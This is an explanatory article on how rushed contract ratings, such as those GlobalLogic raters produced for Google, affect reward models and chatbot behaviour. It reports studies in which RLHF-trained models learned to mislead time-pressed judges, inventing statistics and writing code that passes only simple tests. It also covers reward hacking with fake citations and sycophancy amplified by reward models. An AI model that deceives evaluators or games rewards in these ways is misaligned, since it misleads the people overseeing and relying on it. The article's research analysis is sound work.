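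Liu, Cai and colleagues propose selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, which could easily leave such tasks out. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of these pairs, which is good evidence that the answers are uncontroversial. But if the reward model learned from raters who liked polished answers, it might be very confident about a pair in which the polished answer is wrong. The researchers recommend that experts screen the final set, which would remove such a mistake if the experts had time to look for it.

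### Meeting until both raters agree

GlobalLogic also used consensus meetings to deal with disagreement, according to a worker who spoke to Bansal. Raters met when their labels for the same case differed, but she said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway the group's decision.

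A meeting can still improve a label if the rater with the better evidence persuades the other. For example, if one rater has found the right dose on a reliable website and shows it to the other, both should settle on the correct answer.

Two independent raters who are each 70% accurate will both be right in 49% of cases, both be wrong in 9% and disagree in 42%. If they meet to settle their disagreements, and the more forceful rater wins but is no more likely to be right, the final labels will still be 70% accurate, although the company has paid for a second rater and the meeting. If the rater with the right answer wins 80% of the arguments, accuracy rises to about 83%.

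The records will show complete agreement in both cases, so the company can't tell from them which kind of meeting it is paying for. It could find out by keeping the original labels and having an expert check a sample of the disagreements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to preserve or average out disagreement as one of the choices companies face, and says that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all.

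Meetings also don't correct shared errors, because raters who agree have no reason to meet. If two raters each have an independent 10% chance of spotting a fluent error, both will miss it 81% of the time.

The description of bullying comes from one unnamed worker, so it is weak evidence about how most meetings went. The same worker also said that the guidelines changed too rapidly to enforce consistently, so two careful raters could easily disagree if one was still following an older version.

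### An accuracy of 97%, but against what?

GlobalLogic's 97% accuracy target for content moderators sounds like a high standard, but it means little without knowing what the company compared their labels with. Fraizer, who reported the target, doesn't describe the comparison. There are several possibilities:

- **An expert's verdict.** This would be the best test of accuracy, if the expert had enough time and used the same guidelines. It would also be expensive.
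- **Gold questions.** The result would depend on who wrote the answers and how hard the questions were. A score of 97% on obvious cases may say little about difficult ones.
- **Other moderators' labels.** This would measure agreement. If two equally accurate moderators made independent mistakes in yes-or-no decisions, each would have to be about 98.5% accurate for them to agree 97% of the time. Moderators who shared the same habits could reach 97% much more easily.
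- **A supervisor's or an AI system's label.** Moderators would then have a reason to predict what the supervisor or the system would choose, even when they thought it was wrong.

The mix of tasks also affects how informative an accuracy figure is. If only 3% of the texts broke the rules, a moderator who approved everything would be 97% accurate and catch none of them. A company that cares about safety should also report what share of the harmful texts its moderators catch.

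The number of checks matters too. A moderator whose true accuracy is exactly 97% has about a one-in-three chance of making four or more mistakes in 100 checked tasks and missing the target through bad luck.

Accuracy also depends on the current rules. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines that let a chatbot repeat hateful or explicit material a user had supplied, but not generate such material itself. A moderator who kept flagging slurs that the chatbot had repeated from a user would have made mistakes under the new guidelines, although the same labels had been correct a year earlier. Google told Bansal that its hate speech policies had not changed.

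Limiting moderators' questions to each other, as GlobalLogic does, can make sense because voting works best with independent judgements. But moderators who don't understand a new rule need to ask someone, and forbidding the question leaves some of them to guess.

### What would it cost to get better labels in the first place?

The most direct repair is a longer time limit. At GlobalLogic's starting wage of $16 an hour, going back from 15 minutes to 30 would raise the wage cost of a label from $4 to $8, which is still less than the $12 it would cost to have three people spend 15 minutes each. The search experiments suggest that extra time would probably do little for easy tasks, so a company could save money by giving it only for long or factual answers.

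Managers also have to let people use the time. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024, told Bansal that her first instructions were to put quality before quantity and not to worry about time. Days later, she said, team leaders were asking why a task had taken her an hour.

Specialists cost more per rating but can cost less overall on subjects that laypeople judge poorly. In the earlier example, laypeople were right about 55% of specialised pairs and specialists about 80%. It would take about 70 laypeople with independent errors to reach 80% by majority vote, which at $4 each costs $280 per pair. A specialist paid $100 an hour who spends 15 minutes on the pair costs $25.

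The company needs specialists only for the specialised pairs. With 900 general pairs and 100 specialised ones, using generalists throughout would cost $4,000, and sending the specialised pairs to specialists would raise the total to $6,100. That is about 50% more, but only the specialists' labels on those pairs would be much better than guesses.

### Helping raters with AI

A company can also have an AI system do the searching. Jain and colleagues built one that broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as a measure of confidence.

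The system was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the system was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The researchers therefore used human votes for those 280 sentences and kept the system's labels for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then showed people parts of the system's work on the difficult sentences. Showing search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the system's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. People seem to have done best when they saw the evidence the system had found without its reasoning or verdict.

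With search results and quotations, the majority vote reached 84.5% accuracy on the difficult sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. The times in this table are estimates based on the number of ratings people completed per hour.

| Method | Accuracy on all sentences | Human time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One unpractised rater | 75.1% | 2.4 minutes |
| Majority of five or six unpractised raters | 80.6% | 13 minutes |
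| One practised rater | 82.7% | About 4.6 minutes |
| AI system alone | 87.7% | None |
| AI system, with human votes on difficult sentences | 89.3% | About 2 minutes |
| The same, with AI-selected evidence for the raters | 91.3% | About 4 minutes |

The best method took less than a third of the human time that voting on every sentence took, because people checked only about 15% of them. It still left mistakes in 8.7% of all sentences. In about three-quarters of these, no person checked the label because the AI system was confident in it.

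These times are for single sentences. A 500-word answer might contain 25 sentences, which would take an hour to check at 2.4 minutes each. The actual time would probably be shorter, because many sentences need no checking and one search can settle several. Even so, GlobalLogic's 15 minutes for rating such an answer looks very tight for anyone who wants to check every claim.

In the later round, the selected evidence no longer improved practised raters' accuracy on difficult sentences, and showing the system's verdict and confidence along with everything else lowered their accuracy. A vendor that gives raters an AI assistant would have to keep testing whether it helps. A rater with a short deadline may be more tempted to accept a verdict without reading the evidence, though the experiment didn't test that.

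Written critiques have had similarly mixed results. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in ChatGPT's code, did better than individual people. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. In their experiment, showing raters two opposing AI arguments about a difficult sentence didn't improve accuracy either. A critique can save a rater from searching a whole answer for problems, but the rater still has to judge whether it is correct.

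### Replacing raters with a model trained on their labels

Letting an AI system do all the rating is the cheapest repair per label, and Google may be moving that way. Wired reported in September 2025 that internal documents it had seen suggested GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. The documents suggest a plan to replace raters, but they don't show how accurate the system was or whether Google came to rely on it.

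Such a system could fix some of the problems described in this section. It doesn't get tired or lose pay for reading carefully, and if it learns from many raters, their random mistakes will partly cancel out. It can also search the web, as Google DeepMind's 2025 system did, and newer systems are probably more accurate.

But a system that learns from hurried labels can also learn the raters' shared mistakes. In the example with a fluent error in a fifth of tasks, a system that perfectly predicted the majority of a very large group would be right 80% of the time. If the company tested the system against that majority, it would appear 100% accurate. The company might then use it to train a chatbot without noticing the errors.

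Running the system several times doesn't give the company several independent opinions. *AIR* (2025) compared ways of having an AI model score answers for training. Models trained on a single score, based on the AI rater's most likely output, did 1.9 points better on average than models trained on the average of five scores. Repeated runs can show how confident a system is, as they did for Jain and colleagues, but they are a poor replacement for a second rater with different weaknesses.

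A company that wants to trust an automatic rater therefore still needs some labels from people who had time to get them right. Having a specialist spend an hour on each of 300 pairs, at $100 an hour, would cost $30,000, while 100,000 five-minute labels at $16 an hour cost about $133,000 in wages. The specialist set would be far too small to train most systems, but if it included enough fluent errors, it could show whether the larger set was training a system to prefer them.

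## Do errors in the ratings change how a model behaves?

Google has said at least three times that its raters' work doesn't directly affect its AI:

- In July 2023 it told Alba that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models".
- In December 2024 it told Engadget that they "do not directly impact our algorithms".
- In September 2025 it called them "one of many aggregated data points", in a statement to the Guardian that *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reprints.

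The 2023 statement also said that raters use a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". Feedback can't improve a model without affecting it, so the word "directly" probably still allows for ratings to affect models indirectly.

Human ratings help to train Gemini indirectly, according to Google's technical reports. *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, describes training a reward model on human raters' preferences and using it for RLHF. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also lists human preference data among the material for later training.

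These reports and Google's statements could both be true. Google may count an effect that passes through a reward model as indirect, in which case its statements are weak evidence about whether a rater's mistake can affect the chatbot. Or it may have GlobalLogic's raters evaluate Gemini while other people supply the training labels.

The statements also cover only ratings, but some contractors write or edit text, as Rebecca Jackson-Artis did with the chemotherapy answer. *Gemini* says that example answers for training can come from a human expert or from a model, sometimes with a person revising or reviewing the model's answers. Google hasn't said whether it used Jackson-Artis's edits that way.

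Raters can't answer this question either, because they don't know where their feedback goes or where the answers come from. Alba reports that one rater received an answer that began "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google said it didn't train Bard on ChatGPT's data. The task may have compared Bard with a competitor, but the rater had no way to know.

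Google hasn't published which vendors' labels train reward models, or what share of the training labels came from tasks with very short limits.

### Three uses for the same rating

A company can use a rating to train a reward model, to choose between two versions of a chatbot, or to monitor a product already in use. Google's statements fit the last two uses best, but rating errors can do damage there too.

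A company might compare two versions of a chatbot that are equally good on 80% of prompts. On the other 20%, the new version gives a fluent false answer and the old version gives a plain true one. If 70% of hurried raters prefer the fluent false answers, the new version wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54% of comparisons. With 1,000 pairs, that lead is unlikely to be due to chance, so the company might release the new version. If raters instead preferred the true answers 90% of the time, the new version would win only 42% of comparisons.

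Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but they would still have made the chatbot less accurate. A company that chose every release by such ratings could make its product increasingly fluent and less reliable.

Monitoring is less risky as long as raters keep making mistakes at the same rate. If 20% of answers are false and raters catch half of the false ones, the company will record 90% accuracy. That figure is too high, but it will still fall if the chatbot gets worse. If the vendor then shortens the time limit and raters catch only a quarter of the false answers, recorded accuracy will rise to 95%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. A manager who didn't know about the new limit could easily think the chatbot had improved.

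### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Random error does the least harm to a reward model. Let *p* be the share of raters who really prefer answer A to answer B, and let *e* be the share of labels that come out the wrong way round by chance. A label for A can come from a rater who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and records it wrongly. The observed share for A is therefore

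*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Answer A still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so as a rule of thumb, the company needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to tell which answer people prefer, or 2.8 times as many in this example. Measuring the 90% preference as precisely as before would take about six times the original number.

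| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference for A | Labels needed, compared with no mistakes | What 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1 time | 100,000 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 66% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 58% | 25 times | 4,000 |
| 45% | 54% | 100 times | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough | 0 |

By this measure, if raters flipped 10% of their labels when given 15 minutes, cutting the limit to 5 minutes would be worthwhile as long as they then flipped no more than about 27%.

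### Shared mistakes teach the wrong preference

Engineers often train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The reward model learns scores that match the observed choices. If 90% of raters prefer A, it should put A ahead by ln(90/10), or 2.2 points. If random mistakes reduce the observed share to 74%, the lead falls to 1.05 points, but A still scores higher.

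If 70% of hurried raters prefer a fluent false answer to a plain true one, the reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The model is working as intended, because it correctly predicts what hurried raters choose. As with any systematic error, buying more labels from such raters doesn't correct it.

Training the chatbot can then make the problem bigger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the chatbot close to where it started.

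The table applies their formula to a chatbot that gives the false answer 20% of the time before training. The raters' preferences are invented.

| Strength of training (*β*) | 90% of labels favour the true answer | 74% favour the true answer, after random mistakes | 70% favour the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% false | 20% false | 20% false |
| 1 | 3% | 8% | 37% |
| 3 | Nearly 0% | 1% | 76% |
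| 5 | Nearly 0% | 0.1% | 95% |

Random mistakes weaken the signal, but the company can make up for that by training harder. When raters share the same mistakes, training harder makes the chatbot worse, because it turns a preference held by 70% of raters into an answer that the chatbot gives 95% of the time.

The effect also depends on how often the chatbot gave the false answer before training. If it did so only 1% of the time, training with *β* = 1 would raise that to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that already gives the right answer almost every time hardly changes, because training has few false answers to reinforce. Hurried labels should therefore do the most damage on questions where the chatbot's answers vary between right and wrong.

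### Do real reward models have such a lean?

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they collected 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models.

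On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing responses a higher average score than the corrections. The researchers then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the chosen one agree with the user more often on questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less often on the others.

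This is good evidence that a bias in a reward model can change behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. It doesn't show that time limits caused the bias. Public reward models are trained on many kinds of labels, and a rater with plenty of time may also prefer a reply that spares the user's feelings.

A few strong judgements can also outweigh many weak ones. In the researchers' analysis, the outcome depends on the average of the log-odds, such as the ln(70/30) above. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs, but 99% prefer the correction in a tenth, the average slightly favours the correction. Reliably rejecting the most blatant falsehoods could therefore partly offset raters' mild preference for agreement elsewhere.

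Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the lean is strongest when people judge responses to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. If so, contract raters who judge responses to other people's prompts have an advantage over users who rate replies to their own.

The researchers also propose subtracting points from responses that agree with a false belief. They calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but didn't train a chatbot with it. The method also requires software that can recognise when a response agrees with the user, which is difficult if the user only hints at an opinion.

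Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a reward model can be tested on its own, so a company can look for such problems before training its chatbot. A small set of pairs with fluent errors, labelled by specialists, would also work for this test.

### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), a paper from Google Research, measured how much wrong labels harm a trained model. It estimated that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in common use are noisy, meaning that the recorded choice differs from a more trustworthy one, such as an expert's.

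Their experiment needed known correct answers, so they treated one large model's verdicts as correct. A much smaller model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They corrupted a chosen share of the verdicts on these pairs, then trained the small model on the full set using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The large model then judged how often the trained version beat the untrained one. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for replies in helpful conversations.

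| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | Ten more percentage points could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Training still helped, with a win rate above 50% |
| 50% | Training did harm, with a win rate below 50% |

The formula for random mistakes suggests why the damage speeds up. With 20% of labels flipped, 100,000 labels are as useful as 36,000 perfect ones, but with 45% flipped they are only as useful as 1,000. A slightly shorter time limit may therefore do little harm to a project with a moderate error rate, but it could remove most of the remaining benefit from one where raters are already close to guessing.

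Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Changing the training settings to make the model learn more cautiously generally didn't help. Dropping close pairs worked well when the mistakes were mostly in those pairs, even though it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help when every pair was equally likely to be mislabeled. The researchers measured closeness using scores from the model that defined the correct labels. A real company doesn't have those scores, so filtering would probably work less well in practice.

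The experiment is reassuring about random mistakes, but it didn't test mistakes that hurried raters are likely to share, such as favouring long or confident responses. It tested three kinds of noise. One flipped labels at random, and the other two made mistakes more likely when two responses were close in quality. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage, but a shared preference for polished responses could have a different effect.

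*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with results that look robust. It warns that Qwen2.5 models can sometimes appear to improve even with a spurious reward, partly because they may have seen the test questions before. Researchers who trained such a model on bad labels and saw its score rise could wrongly conclude that the labels were fine.

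### Can a chatbot learn to fool people in a hurry?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots on people who had a few minutes to judge each answer. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program.

The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork for the reading questions and ten students with programming experience for the code. Participants had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They judged answers from the pre-RLHF and post-RLHF versions of the model without knowing which version had produced them.

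| Task | What the model learned from | Wrong answers that people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judges with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. In all three cases, people approved of the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more correct.

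After training, the model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the person judging it cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running a few simple tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a person tried.

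In this experiment, only the people who judged the finished models worked under time limits. None of the training labels came from raters with a three-minute limit, so the experiment doesn't show how hurried labels affect a model.

The limits probably made people easier to fool, though. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which take an average reader about 16 minutes, so in three minutes a person could read only about a fifth of one. But Wen and colleagues had no comparison group with unlimited time, so they can't say how much of the increase came from the time limit.

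Models trained on true correctness gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from RLHF itself.

### A challenge to that result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for these experiments and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the options and the argument, but not the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the text supported it.

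The chatbot didn't get enough of the text either. During training, the code cut each text off so early that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. On those questions, the model could raise its score only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, their models learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward model's scores. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

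This is a strong objection to the size of the original effect, but it leaves some questions open. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the test with people. They also changed several things at once. When they restored the missing-text problem and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of scores rising as accuracy fell disappeared. So the newer model or its other settings mattered too. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read.

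Chandna and colleagues say the original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They answered that those judges had other help checking the arguments.

Both results are relevant to contract raters. A reward model without access to the text is in much the same position as a rater with no time to look anything up, because both can judge only how convincing an argument sounds. The original experiment shows what a chatbot may learn from such a judge, even if the researchers created that judge by accident.

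The rerun is more encouraging. Its reward model helped a chatbot become more accurate on questions whose answers were in the text, even though it also learned from human preferences like those in Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues describe such votes as often coming from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute. A large language model has already learned a lot before it is trained on any labels, so it may learn to favor correct answers in general from votes that are often careless. This might work less well for a drug dose that appears nowhere in the conversation.

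A hurried rater can easily reward citations without checking them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking the references, and that preference labelling skips this time-consuming step. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. If checking a reference takes one minute, an answer with five references needs five minutes for that alone. A chatbot whose raters never open the links could earn the same score for invented references as for real ones.

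### Has anyone traced a public failure to the ratings?

In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, which puts an AI-written summary above search results. Within weeks, its summaries included suggestions to a user to put glue on pizza dough so the cheese would stick, and to eat rocks. Google called the queries "edge cases" and removed the strange responses by hand.

A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that people who worked on the model weren't really surprised, because they had seen a lot of "crazy stuff". He remembered an immediate focus on quality afterwards. His account suggests that raters knew the system could fail badly, but it doesn't suggest that their time limits caused these failures. Bansal's article doesn't trace either answer to the ratings.

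Bad answers have other plausible causes. AI Overviews summarises web pages, so it can repeat a joke from a website as fact. The search may also find the wrong page, or the model may misinterpret the right one. Careful raters could have trained the model to rely less on doubtful pages, but they might never have seen a similar case. If such a failure happens once in 100,000 searches, a batch of 10,000 rated answers has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

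To show that rushed ratings caused a model's failure, an investigator would need to find the labels on similar answers and show that hurried raters approved those answers more often than unhurried raters did. The investigator would then have to retrain the model with corrected labels and see whether the failure became less common. Only the company has the records and the model to do this.

A general change in a chatbot's behaviour is easier to trace to its training than a single strange answer is. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a change for the worse on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues also say that chatbots in public use have learned to mislead people, but they attribute this to training on feedback from users, not from paid raters.

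There is evidence that a skewed preference signal can change how a chatbot that the public uses behaves. None of it so far implicates contract raters or their time limits. But companies know far more about the causes of their failures than they publish, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that contract ratings do no harm.

### How much do AI companies still depend on human labels?

Google's reports suggest that human ratings have become a smaller part of training. *Gemini* describes a reward model that learns from raters' preferences. By 2025, Google was emphasising verifiable rewards, where software can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program or comparing the solution to a maths problem with a known result. It was also emphasising feedback from a model that judges answers, and it used Gemini to help control the quality of its training data. But Google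 still used human preference data, and it hasn't said how much of the total feedback came from people.

Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue, but they can be too weak. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model with feedback from software that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong. A company that replaces hurried raters with hastily written tests could get a similar result.

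AI judges can also make mistakes about as often as people do. Gao and colleagues collected published estimates that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences and 15% to 34% of AI judges' preferences were noisy on MT-Bench, a set of test questions. Those figures date from 2023, and newer judges are probably better.

Human labels matter most where software can't check the answer. A program can check the solution to an equation, but not whether a chatbot broke bad news kindly or whether a vague medical question called for a warning. Researchers also still use human judgements to train AI judges. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, for example, compares a reward model's critiques with critiques people wrote for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset.

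There is also still a market for human work. A single OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to the document Cox obtained.

People also still help decide which chatbot looks best. Google advertised in its 2025 report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than its predecessor on LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena. On a standard Elo scale, that lead means people would prefer the new model about 67% of the time. The voters are members of the public, not contract raters, and they don't have to check the facts before they vote.

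As companies use fewer human labels, each remaining one may have more influence. If an AI judge is trained on 10,000 human labels and then scores a million answers, it gives 100 scores for every human label, and it could repeat any preference the raters shared. But having fewer labels also makes it relatively cheap to improve them. At GlobalLogic's starting wage, going back from 15 minutes per label to 30 would cost an extra $40,000 for all 10,000.
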